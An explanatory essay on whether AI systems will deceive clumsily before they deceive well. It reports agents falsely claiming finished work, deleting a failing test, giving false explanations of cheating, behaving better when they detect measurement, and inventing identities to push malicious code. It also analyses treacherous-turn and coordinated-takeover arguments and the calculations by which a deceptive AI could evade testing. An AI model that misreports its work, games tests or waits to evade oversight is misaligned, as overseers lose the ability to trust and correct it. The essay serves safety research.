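# The window between detectable and successful AI deception

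## What the window is and why it matters

AI deception is behaviour by an AI system that leads a person or another AI system to believe something false in a way that serves the deceiving system's aim. AI risk researchers disagree about how this ability will develop. Some expect AI systems to deceive badly before they deceive well, so that for several model generations (major releases in a developer's series of models) people will catch most attempts and can learn from them. Others think this stage will be short or invisible, or will never come. The stage, if there is one, is the window between detectable and successful deception.

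Coding agents are language models that open files, run commands and write software with little supervision. They provide examples from near both ends of the window. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and logged everything each agent read. In 774 of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread, and in 409 of those it still claimed a complete review. Anyone who compares the report with the log can see that the claim is false.

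Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November 2026, was harder to catch. A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a few days of tests on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. An automatic grader marked some of the model's solutions as cheating. The tester skimmed them, found the model's explanations sensible and suspected a bug in the grader. The tester then looked more closely and found that the explanations were false. The numbers in them differed slightly from the ones in the model's code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. Without the grader's flag, the tester would have had little reason to look more closely.

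### What counts as strategic deception

Neither case shows whether the model was trying to mislead anyone. Smyth and colleagues deliberately left that question out, since their criterion only compares a statement with a log. An agent may make a false report by mistake because it has lost track of what it read. A record of the model's reasoning can provide better evidence of intent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reproduces a session in which an agent had to convert a set of software tests to a new format. The agent deleted one test that kept failing, mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests, with a green tick beside the claim.

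Strategic deception means causing a false belief in someone *because* the false belief serves the deceiver's aim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a similar definition and explains with animals why the "because" is hard to establish. A stick insect fools predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a belief about what the opponent will conclude, and would act differently if that belief changed. Researchers can therefore tell a habit from a plan by varying what the target believes and watching whether the behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner is probably acting from habit. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment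 on a language model by altering its prompt, but few of the published examples of AI deception include this check.

Instructed role-play is a further complication. In one item from MASK, a test of model honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but it surrounded the lie with descriptions of its own posture and gaze, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone. They also told Gemini that it was a different model called Qwen, and it held to this claim so firmly that they thought the prompt had changed what it believed. If so, its false answers about itself were honest. An experiment that orders a model to lie can measure how well it lies, but gives no evidence that it would lie without being told to.

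Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does, and it does not require falsehood. A sales agent that wins a customer over with an accurate list of a product's merits has persuaded without deceiving. Deception does not require false statements either. In the file-review study, Grok-4.6 had 82 incomplete runs. It explicitly claimed a complete review in only 8 of them, but in another 54 it did not mention the gap, which leaves a reader with much the same wrong impression.

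Some researchers would drop intent from the definition. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count a signal as deceptive when it gives the receiver a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the sender stands to gain. To exclude honest mistakes, they look for false signals that recur in similar situations and become more likely the more useful they are. This approach is easier to apply than a test of motives, and it covers learned habits that Smith and colleagues would exclude. One strong argument for the stricter definition is that a developer can measure a habit such as flattery and train it away by ordinary means, whereas a system that reasons about what its overseers believe may undermine the measurement.

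Much of what people catch AIs doing today is borderline deception. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports that the models he works with often oversell what they have done and hide where they cut corners, but he has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. He suspects this behavior comes from a jumble of learned drives towards looking successful, not from a deliberate plan.

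### Three quantities and four outcomes

How often a model attempts deception, its propensity, is separate from how well it deceives. In the tests that peralice describes, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. Fable 5.2 was the most honest model tested by that measure, but its false explanations nearly fooled a person who was looking for cheating. Propensity also depends on circumstances. On one task, adding one line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A test may therefore understate a model's propensity if the model recognises that it is being tested.

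Two more quantities describe what becomes of the attempts. Detectability is the chance that a named observer, with named tools, recognises a deceptive attempt as deceptive. The observer and the tools have to be part of the definition, because a false claim to have read a file is easy to expose with the log and very hard to expose from the agent's final message alone. Effectiveness is the chance that an attempt achieves what it was for. The window is then the run of model generations in which systems do attempt deception, observers usually detect it, and it seldom succeeds. If propensity is zero there is no window in this sense, since with no attempts there is nothing from which to estimate the other two. (Measuring all this over several generations raises problems of its own, which come later.)

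It is tempting to treat detectability and effectiveness as opposites, so that every lie somebody catches is a lie that failed. They are not, as a count of 100 imaginary attempts makes clear:

| | Someone recognises the deception | Nobody recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt fails | 50 (caught and failed) | 5 (failed unnoticed) |
| The attempt succeeds | 30 (caught after succeeding) | 15 (succeeded unnoticed) |

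Here detectability is 80% and effectiveness is 45%. A developer who knew only the first figure would think the problem was under control, even though nearly half of the attempts succeeded.

An incident from the summer of 2026 belongs in the top left cell, though only just. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented online identities and used them to press a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the agents' conduct as "sustained, unsanctioned action directed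 at real people and organisations". The maintainer rejected the code, but AISI discovered the attempt separately, when general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. It had no dedicated monitoring of the exercise in real time. If the traffic had been less conspicuous, the attempt could have failed unnoticed, because volunteers routinely reject bad contributions, and AISI would have learned nothing about the model.

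The best-known case of an AI lie caught after it succeeded dates from 2023. During tests before its release, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and the worker helped. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies the lie as strategic fabrication. The testers knew about the lie because they were reading the model's output, but reading it did not stop the lie from working.

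Detection can also come late and take some effort. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. The model produced a plot with uncertainty bands that looked just as he had hoped, but it had dropped a source of uncertainty that it judged too large and then smoothed the curve. When asked to check its work for mistakes, it found none. Schwartz knew the field well enough to spot the problem, though a reader without his training might well have accepted the plot. He decided that he would have to check every step himself.

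There is no record of the attempts that succeed unnoticed, so researchers have to estimate them indirectly, for instance by planting something for the model to miss. Smyth and colleagues hid defects in the files they gave their agents. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. A user who believed the false claim would have no reason to look for the missed defects.

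### Learning from failure

Developers make AI systems safer in large part by finding failures, changing the training or safeguards, and testing again. After Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real systems in other cybersecurity tests (a failure of restraint more than of honesty), Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a simulation and ran two newer models through it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates the company called concerning. But they took those actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which makes the result hard to interpret. It can be difficult to tell whether a correction worked even when the original failure was easy to see.

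Undetected deception makes this feedback false. Developers train current models partly by rewarding work that human or automated graders rate highly. An agent will probably score lower if it skips the hard part of a task and says so. If it doesn't mention the skipped work and the grader doesn't notice, the run scores as a success, and training makes the behaviour more likely. Greenblatt tentatively blames this kind of reward for the overselling he sees. In his experience, models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, and AI reviewers sometimes pass cheating even when told to look for that exact kind. He argues that safety research is especially exposed because so much of it is hard to check.

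Successful correction can also make test results misleading. Suppose a model has ten deceptive habits, and its developer finds eight through testing and trains them away. The tests now find nothing because they cannot detect the two that remain. The share of the model's deceptive habits that the tests can detect has fallen from 80% to zero, although the model has not become better at deceiving. Chen and colleagues expect a stronger effect, a cycle in which each countermeasure selects for deception that evades it. In either case, a fall in the number of lies caught is weak evidence of honesty unless someone also knows how many the tests would miss.

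A window would also help researchers test deception detectors. Smith and colleagues argue that research on detectors lacks the examples it most needs, which are cases that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception. Clumsy attempts by systems too weak to do much harm would be a fairly safe source of them.

Whether there will be such a supply depends on three questions. The first is whether skill at deception grows gradually. If each generation of models is only slightly better at deceiving than the last, there should be some generations whose lies mostly fail. If the ability arrives in a jump between two releases, a developer may go from a model that cannot deceive to one that does it well, with no model in between whose lies it could catch.

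It is unclear whether AI systems will try to deceive before they can do it well. A system that can tell its lies would fail has a reason to behave well until they would work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this scenario the treacherous turn. In the opposite scenario, the sordid stumble, a system reveals its undesirable values before it can hide them. Today's coding agents often make false claims that people can expose by checking a log, but the stakes are small and the agents are perhaps not following any plan. This is at best indirect evidence about how a system with something larger to hide would behave.

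It also matters whether anyone looks at the evidence and acts on it. A log can show that a model never read a file, but a person who reads only the final message won't see that. Zhang found the deleted test by going back through some 8,600 recorded sessions. In the public part of that collection, about 2% of sessions contained severe overselling. Responses to a discovery can range from changing an estimate to halting a release. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and it made Fable 5.1 generally available.

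## Does unskilled deception have to come before skilled deception?

The expectation that AI systems will lie badly before they lie well goes back to a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the open-source system OpenCog. They wrote in 2014 and 2015, before chatbots became widely useful. Both imagined an AI that grows from well below human intelligence to well above it, but they disagreed about what its overseers would see along the way.

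### The treacherous turn and the web of lies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an AI whose aims differ from those of its makers. While it is weak, it cooperates, and more reliably as it gets smarter, because it understands that people could still reprogram it or switch it off. When it is strong enough to win, it takes control "without warning or provocation". Bostrom uses the term "conception of deception" for the moment when an AI first realises that it should hide its thoughts. From then on, people can learn little about its aims from its good behaviour. Reading its thoughts may not help much either, since an AI that expects this has a reason to hide the revealing ones.

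Leaving aside whether an AI would really wait, the scenario depends on the strong assumption that it could hide its aims well almost as soon as it had the idea of hiding them. If it needed a long period of practice first, its overseers would have a chance to catch it. People usually need that practice. A novice poker player understands what a bluff is long before he can bluff good opponents successfully.

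Language models don't need to be especially clever to get the idea of deceiving people, because they can learn it from stories. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret, and a model trained on much of the internet will have learned from many such stories. Carrying out a deception is harder. The agent in Zhang's coding session didn't tell the user that it had deleted a test, but it mentioned the deletion in its reasoning. An AI that had reached Bostrom's conception of deception would have tried to keep the deletion out of both its report and its reasoning.

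In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel argued that it would usually be easier for a growing AI to have human values than to fake them. This claim, which he called the Value Learning Thesis, assumes that the AI's teachers consistently instil some version of human values, both in the abstract and through real interactions with it, as it develops to human level. It also assumes that the AI has little computing power beyond the minimum it needs to do what they ask.

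A learner in that position has to use its resources sparingly. A sincere learner can simply act on its values, but a pretender has to work out what a sincere one would do in each situation while also pursuing something else. Bostrom and others point to the complexity of human values as a reason to think an AI will fail to acquire them. Goertzel argues that the same complexity makes them hard to fake. He adds that a web of lies "rapidly gets very complicated", and that people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting its ways.

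Part of his inspiration came from Richard Loosemore, who argued that a badly mistaken AI would give itself away early. Suppose an AI decides to make people happy by putting them all on dopamine drips, while fully understanding that nobody meant that by "happiness". Loosemore thought the same fault would have appeared in small tasks long before. For example, the AI might have written a sonnet when a programmer told it to put a red block on a green one. This argument is reasonable for an AI with a general defect in how it connects plans to instructions. It is much weaker for Bostrom's AI, which follows instructions correctly because it knows people are checking.

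Goertzel's essay supports two predictions. If having the values is easier than faking them, a well-taught AI will seldom try to deceive anyone, so there will be almost no deception to detect and therefore no window. If an AI does try to fake the values, the effort of keeping up the pretence should cause it to make mistakes. People would have a series of unskilled deceivers to learn from only if the second prediction is correct.

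Several of Goertzel's conditions fit current models poorly. These models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they have computing power to spare for deciding what to tell people. They also learn by predicting text from an enormous range of writers, including liars and novelists, which makes pretending easier than he supposed. A prompt alone was enough to get Gemini 2.5 Pro to play a secret agent who lies to the President. Goertzel expected systems built purely on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to be too inefficient to matter here. Reinforcement learning is a large part of how today's models are trained, though not all of it.

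The web of lies can also be very small. A coding agent that falsely claims to have read every file makes one false statement at the end of a session, and it may never have to say anything consistent with that claim later. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's exercise came closer to what Goertzel had in mind, since it had to keep several invented people consistent, but it was not exposed by an inconsistency in its story. Agents that work with the same colleagues for months would test Goertzel's argument better, because what they said later would have to fit what they had said before.

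### A dispute about the middle stage

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides Bostrom's story into three stages. At low intelligence, an AI can do only simple tasks, so any difference between its values and its makers' has no practical effect. At an intermediate level, it realises that its values differ from what people want, that people would shut it down if it acted on its own values, and that it can successfully pretend to share theirs. At a high level, it takes control.

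The dispute is about the intermediate stage. As Baum and colleagues read him, Goertzel thinks an AI will probably show its undesirable values before it learns that people object to them or how to fake better ones. He had no name for this view, so they called it the sordid stumble.

An AI that acts on bad values before it knows of any reason to hide them has not attempted deception, so Goertzel's prediction differs slightly from a prediction that people will catch AIs lying. Its overseers learn that its values are bad, and can correct them or shut the AI down, but they don't learn how well a later system will lie. By the time a later system starts lying, it may be intelligent enough to do it well. A window exists only if an AI knows enough to try to deceive people but not enough to succeed, like a child who denies eating the chocolate that is still on his face. So Goertzel could be right about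 the stumble even if there is no window.

Baum and colleagues add that whether deception succeeds depends on how closely people check as well as on the AI's skill, so even an unskilled AI can deceive people who barely look. In the file-review study, for instance, the false claims were crude only to someone who had the log. If everyone who opens a log spots the false claim, but people open only one log in twenty, detectability is 5%, however clumsy the model is. As agents produce more work, people will probably read a smaller share of it, so the window could close without any model getting better at lying. It could also reopen if somebody built a reliable tool that read every log.

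To see how much the dispute matters, Baum and colleagues put it into a fault tree, a diagram that risk analysts use to break an accident down into the events it requires. In their tree the probability of an AI catastrophe is the product of six probabilities. They set three of these to 1, because Bostrom and Goertzel's disagreement does not concern them, which leaves

P = P3 × P4 × P5.

P4 is the chance that people fail to make the AI's goals safe, and P5 is the chance that the AI does not make its own goals safe either. Deception affects P3, the chance that nobody contains the AI in time, because people who recognise bad values early can act while the AI is still weak. If P4 and P5 are both 0.5, cutting P3 from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The benefit of a window could be larger, because developers who caught an early system with bad values might also learn how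 to give the next one better values, which would also lower P4.

Michaël Trazzi later laid the dispute out as a timeline. An AI first learns that a supervisor is watching, then realises that it would prefer not to be watched, and then begins to conceal things deliberately. Trazzi argued that Bostrom and Goertzel disagree mainly about how long the middle steps will last and how obvious the AI's bad aims will be during them. He compared the AI to a child whose parents have time to correct its values before it can deceive them. Goertzel's expectation is the better one if the middle steps last long enough for people to notice and respond, while Bostrom's is better if they are over in a day.

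Readers objected that unskilled deception need not come first. Before it has done anything wrong, an AI might work out which of its actions a supervisor cannot evaluate, and then there would be no early misdeeds to notice. Another reader imagined an AI that sees no practical way to replace humanity until it is far above human level. Until then it would sincerely try to please people, so the stage of concealment could be very short.

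Language models also depart from the timeline because they learn about supervisors, tests and lies from text before anyone gives them a job, so they may complete the first step before they have any aims worth hiding. Developers replace models every few months, so the length of the middle steps is best counted in releases. The number could be small, since Fable 5.2 reacted much more strongly than Fable 5.1 to the line about measurement in peralice's tests. That is a large change for one release, but it comes from a single task, and responding to observation is not the same as lying well.

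### What people can study in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic than Bostrom. Point 13 of his *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) is that many problems of controlling a superintelligence will not appear in systems weak enough to be safe. His example is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look better aligned with its makers' aims, deceiving the programmers and perhaps the training process.

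Deception is special because it can hide other problems. If nobody knows how early it will appear relative to the others, Yudkowsky suggests guessing that it falls in the middle. About half of the problems would then first arise after AIs had begun to disguise themselves. Researchers could try to produce these later problems in the laboratory ahead of time, but they would have to foresee the right ones, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that still worked on much stronger systems.

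The argument about hidden problems depends on AIs disguising themselves well from the start. If the first ones to try do it badly, people may still see the problems that arise soon afterwards.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts much of Yudkowsky's case in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks that beyond some level of capability, AIs with a wide range of motives would all behave well in training, because doing so would preserve their influence. He also agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he does not accept that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand.

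On point 13, Christiano says it seems possible to study this kind of deception in advance. He also argues that its ability to hide other problems makes little difference to the overall odds, because unsolved deception would kill people whatever else it hid, while solving it would let them see and study the other problems.

The last step assumes that people can tell when they have solved deception, which is doubtful if training removes only the lies that tests can detect. Christiano's claim about advance study is easier to defend, partly because it does not require AIs to go through a stage of unskilled deception on their own. Researchers can instruct or train a model to lie and practise detecting its lies.

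Goertzel (2015) had proposed something similar in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, his long review of Bostrom's book. He admits that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn in principle, but he sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests experiments on AIs below human level to find out what conditions produce such a turn, and whether a closer relationship between an AI and its creators makes it less likely. All such experiments share the weakness Yudkowsky identified, which is that a lie arranged by researchers may not resemble the lies that matter.

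Christiano also doubts that AIs could hide their abilities for long while lying in wait, as Yudkowsky often imagines them doing. Developers constantly train AIs to produce impressive results, and training weeds out systems that hold back. So before an AI that can design molecular machines, there should be one that openly does something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument against hidden abilities but a much weaker one against hidden aims, since an AI with bad aims can still do excellent work.

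People can still control Fable 5.2, but it already shows a mild form of Yudkowsky's example by behaving better when it is being measured. This behavior gives researchers something to study, as Christiano expected. It does not refute point 13, which is mostly a warning about the problems that come after disguise begins.

### What a lack of signs can prove

The order in which these abilities arrive also affects how much AI can help with its own safety. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building a system just good enough to help find better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve the whole problem at once. This requires AIs that are useful as researchers but not yet dangerous, and readers of the post argued about whether such AIs would exist.

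One objection is that if developers select research proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, they also select proposals that fool the reviewer, whatever the AI's skill or intentions. A commenter illustrated this by supposing that, among all possible texts of 10,000 bits, 2^200 are proposals that look promising and 2^100 of those would work. A system that picks at random from the promising-looking proposals would find a working one once in 2^100 tries, and selecting harder for proposals that look promising would not improve its chances.

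In a process like this, nobody would see a clumsy stage, because unconvincing proposals would never get past the reviewer. More careful review helps, as Baum and colleagues would expect. Another commenter guessed that 2^300 texts might survive a quick check during training, but only 2^150 would survive an expert thinking about them for five years. Even then, wrong proposals would outnumber right ones by about 2^50 to one.

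The reply was that the same count applies to proposals by human researchers, yet it is only partly true that almost everything convincing they write is wrong. Neither people nor language models produce texts at random, so the count is weak evidence of how often a real system would mislead its reviewers. It does help explain how convincing falsehoods could appear without any practice at lying.

The argument about deception itself began when a commenter observed that the language models of 2022 were becoming useful without any sign of deceptive misalignment, or even of its prerequisites, such as awareness of the training procedure. The commenter guessed that for five to ten years or more, people would get useful alignment work out of AIs that could not yet deceive them. The reply was that deception is meant not to show signs, so a lack of signs is not significant evidence unless the model is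 really incompetent at deceiving.

The forecaster answered that at least the prerequisites should be visible, and that models would plausibly deceive imperfectly before they deceived perfectly. Another comment compared the models of the time to a deceptive four-year-old whose parents catch the first lie. The critic did not dispute this, but it was a prior, an expectation that people bring to the evidence, and the critic thought the argument relied heavily on it.

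Whether unskilled deception comes first strongly affects what testers should conclude when a test finds no deception. Suppose two testers examine the same model, and each initially thinks there is a 40% chance that it is deceptive. One expects a deceptive model to be clumsy, and the other expects it to be skilled. Their test catches a clumsy deceiver 80% of the time and a skilled one 5% of the time, and it never raises a false alarm. They run the test, and it finds no deception.

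| | Tester who expects clumsiness | Tester who expects skill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clumsy deceiver, before the test | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a skilled deceiver, before the test | 10% | 35% |
| Chance of any deceiver, after finding nothing | 21% | 36% |
| Chance of a skilled deceiver, after finding nothing | 13% | 35% |

The clean result roughly halves the first tester's suspicion and barely changes the second's. Both are reasoning correctly. A lack of signs is some evidence of honesty, but how much depends on whether the tester already believed that bad liars come first. It is not evidence against a skilled deceiver. The first tester now thinks a skilled deceiver is slightly more likely than before, because the test has mostly ruled out the clumsy kind.

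A record of how earlier models lied could show which tester has the better prior. Since 2022 people have caught many clumsy false claims, which fits the forecaster's expectation that imperfect deceivers would come first. The record is biased, though, because clumsy claims are the easiest to find. It took an expert like Schwartz to spot the flaw in Claude's plot, and an automatic grader to prompt a second look at Fable 5.2's explanations.

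The forecast of five to ten quiet years has been less accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 both helped Schwartz and misled him in the same project. In 2022, the forecaster was reassured by models' lack of awareness, but Fable 5.2's sensitivity to measurement is close to that awareness.

These cases do not settle the 2022 argument, which was about deceptive alignment rather than lying in general. A deceptively aligned AI behaves well in training because doing so serves a hidden aim. The forum post *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* explains that this term is much more specific than "deceptive AI". A coding agent that lies about finishing a task is deceptive, but it need not have any hidden aim beyond getting a good grade. People could catch thousands of such lies and still not know how clumsy the first deceptively aligned systems will be.

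## Would a deceptive system wait until it could succeed?

AI systems could get better at deception gradually without people ever seeing a run of failed attempts. Suppose one generation of models could fool its overseers 30% of the time if it tried, the next 50% and a later one 90%. If the first two never try, the overseers catch nothing, and the first attempt they face will probably work. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an extreme case of this, with control of the world at stake. A milder version requires only an AI that can judge its chances of success and has a reason to hold back when they are poor.

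### The argument over identical AIs

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger expected advanced AIs to be very similar to one another. Training such a system would cost far more than running it, so its developer would run many copies. Most other organisations would buy or rent it, and the few that trained their own would use a method that had already worked. If so, either nearly all the AIs in use would share their makers' aims or nearly none would.

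Hubinger thought that if advanced AIs were nearly identical, a warning shot for deception was unlikely, meaning a visible failure that shows the danger before it becomes catastrophic. If the first advanced AI was deceptive and its developer missed this in training, its many copies could coordinate, wait for the best moment and turn on people all at once. He thought slow, continuous development could also lead to a world of near-identical AIs.

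A critic in the comments replied that the argument relied on a jump after all, because the AIs as a group would have to go from barely managing any deception to carrying out a coordinated takeover. The critic listed several ways a warning could come earlier. An AI might try a deceptive plan and bungle it. An AI whose developer was about to replace it might try a plan it knew was unlikely to work. A very incompetent AI might do something bad enough to show what a stronger one built the same way would do. People or another AI might expose a deceptive AI. Similarity between AIs makes it less likely that one will expose another, but the critic saw no reason for it to affect the other kinds of warning. Hubinger seemed to be assuming that any system able to deceive people could also hide that it was deceptive.

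Hubinger answered that if a model could not hide its deception, its developer would presumably find out during training and not deploy it. On this view, there could still be a window in which models that deceive badly are caught, but the developer would catch them before release and the public might never hear of it.

How much a developer finds depends on whether the AI can tell a test from real use. A calculation in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) covers the best case for the developer, in which the AI cannot tell them apart at all. The AI picks one probability p of misbehaving and applies it to every task. If it misbehaves in any of N tests, the developer doesn't deploy it and it gets nothing. Once deployed, it gets 1 for each task on which it misbehaves and a smaller amount, u, for each task on which it complies. It therefore chooses p to maximise

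(1 − p)^N × [p + (1 − p)u].

With 1,000 tests and u = 0, the AI's best choice is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks, and the tests will catch it about 63% of the time. If compliance is worth even a hundredth as much to it as misbehaviour, its best choice is never to misbehave. The tests then produce no warning, but the AI also does no harm, because it has to keep behaving well in real use.

Current models can often tell tests from real use, as Fable 5.2's response to the line about measurement suggests. An AI that reliably recognises tests can pass all of them and misbehave later, the case that worried Hubinger.

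### The mutinous crew

Another commenter defended Hubinger's conclusion without assuming any sudden jump in ability. The commenter separated the ability to take over the world from the abilities to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would work, all of which can grow gradually. But if AIs become good at deceiving and at judging their chances before they are strong enough to take over, they will not try until they are likely to succeed, so their first attempt will probably work.

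The defender compared the AIs to the crew of a ship. A captain who suspects a mutiny will probably not see a few failed attempts first. Sailors who want to mutiny keep quiet until morale is low enough, the captain is unpopular enough, and enough of them know that the others feel the same way. Discontent can build for months while the captain sees an obedient crew.

A real captain has one advantage: sailors have different interests, so one of them may inform on the others. Copies of a single AI may include no such informer, and this is where Hubinger's argument depends most on their similarity.

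The critic accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but did not think this mattered much for predicting the future, because AIs would deceive people about smaller things first. Humans lie to each other even when they can't take over the world. An AI might, for instance, trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money and spend it on something else. The defender replied that the executive would try to get the money back or shut the AI down, so the AI would have a reason to wait in that case too. It might go ahead if it had a short-term goal it could achieve before anyone noticed, or if it could use the money to put itself beyond the executive's control.

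### How bad does a warning have to be?

The people in this argument had been using "warning shot" to mean different things. The defender meant an event in which someone died or millions of dollars were lost, because its purpose was to alarm people who had ignored the evidence so far. The critic counted any event that could create a consensus among experts, and thought that something caught in training could do that. For Hubinger, a deployed model had to cause obvious harm in the real world. He contrasted studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory with having Chernobyl as an example.

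The critic even counted as a warning shot the case of an AI in a boat-racing video game that scored more points by going round in circles than by finishing the race. The defender agreed that, by that standard, seeing no warning shots at all would probably mean there had been a jump. So much of the dispute, though not all of it, was about the definition of a warning shot. Even under Hubinger's definition, the critic found it implausible that gradual progress would bring no warning shot for deception, and gave probabilities that fell from 95% for incidents with minor damage to 20% for a failed takeover.

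They also disagreed about how people would respond. The defender expected small incidents to make institutions only moderately more careful, and a failed takeover to make them much more so. If that is right, a hundred minor lies may prompt less caution than a single frightening one. The critic thought the smaller incidents could make institutions careful enough.

In AISI's exercise, the Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code past a maintainer. The attempt shows how much the standard matters. It meets the critic's standard because it is good evidence for experts. It probably fails Hubinger's, since it happened during a test and the maintainer rejected the code. It clearly fails the defender's original standard, because nobody died or lost millions.

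### When an attempt pays

A simple calculation shows how the same growth in skill can lead to many visible failures or almost none. Suppose that an AI gains G if a deception succeeds and loses L if people catch it, both compared with not trying. To keep things simple, assume that people catch every attempt that fails and none that succeeds. If the chance of success is q, an attempt is worth qG − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive when

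q > L/(G + L).

The table compares an AI that has a lot to gain with one that has a lot to lose, assuming the chance of success rises steadily over five generations.

| Generation | Chance of success | Value of trying if G = 4 and L = 1 | Value of trying if G = 1 and L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

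With G = 4 and L = 1, the AI can expect to gain from an attempt once the chance of success passes 20%. The first attempt comes in generation two, and people catch it 70% of the time. If the AI also makes one attempt in each of the three later generations, people can expect to catch 1.6 of the four. With G = 1 and L = 4, the AI can't expect to gain until the chance of success passes 80%. The first attempt then comes in generation five, and people catch it only 10% of the time. Before that attempt, their records look the same as they would if the AI were honest.

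Harsh penalties, such as deleting every model caught lying, therefore raise L and deter weak attempts. That is good in itself, but those are also the attempts from which the developer could have learned with the least harm.

The chance of detection also depends on the number of attempts. If AIs in generation five make 20 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of being caught, the chance that people catch at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Even a very skilled population of deceivers would probably give itself away. But on average nine attempts succeed for every one that people catch, so this is only reassuring if the successes are survivable, as they would be for padded expense claims but not for takeovers.

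The 88% figure also depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If 20 copies of one model use the same trick against the same monitor, they may all get through or all fail, and the chance of a capture drops back to 10%. If they use five different tricks, with four copies sharing each, the chance is about 41%. Copies that coordinate can also combine their efforts into a single attempt, and they have good reason to. One capture could expose them all, which makes L much larger for each copy.

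### Why an AI might try too early

For everyday lies, L is often close to zero. A coding agent that falsely claims to have read every file loses very little if the user finds out. With G = 1 and L = 0.05, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 5%, so even generation one would try, and people would catch it 90% of the time. The false claims in Smyth and colleagues' study fit this pattern, although the agents may not have weighed gains against losses.

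An AI with a larger plan has more to lose from a small lie, because getting caught would make people look harder at everything else it does. In one example from later discussions, an AI that runs a factory and an AI that audits it could collude to hide a problem. If both plan far enough ahead, they will realise that the collusion would probably be discovered eventually, and both will behave until they are much more capable. People would then catch small lies mostly from AIs with short-term aims. Catching these would still give people practice at detecting lies, but it would be little evidence of whether a more patient AI was waiting.

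An AI can also misjudge its chances. Suppose the cautious AI with G = 1 and L = 4 overestimates its chance of success by 0.35. It then makes its first attempt in generation three, when it has an even chance of failing. An underestimate would make it wait longer, but when there are many AIs, the most overconfident one makes the first attempt. In one simulation, a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years they need to prepare before attacking. The estimates average ten years, which is correct, with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack typically comes after less than four years, or after about seven and a half if there are only ten AIs.

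This result depends on the AIs making different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model will probably make much the same estimate, so they may be no more likely to include a reckless one than a handful would be. A careful AI could also insist on a wide margin for error, though not every AI will necessarily be that careful. Even if the most overconfident AI does act early, people may not take its attempt as a serious warning, because it will probably be bad at other things too and may seem more amusing than dangerous.

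In 2026, some people writing about warning shots put more weight on how uneven AI abilities had turned out to be. A model can be very good at writing code but poor at guessing what a security team is watching, so it might, for example, start copying itself to an outside computer without knowing about an extra layer of monitoring. The Mythos 5 agent kept up several false identities, but its network traffic exposed it.

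A plan succeeds only if every part of it does. If an AI has a 95% chance of writing the code it needs, a 95% chance of fooling the people it talks to and a 40% chance of avoiding the monitors, its overall chance is about 36%. An AI that judges itself by its best abilities will try much too soon. However, uneven abilities help people only if the AI is weak at lying or at judging its own limits. If it is good at both, as the defender supposed, it will know that it has only a 40% chance of avoiding the monitors and wait for that to improve.

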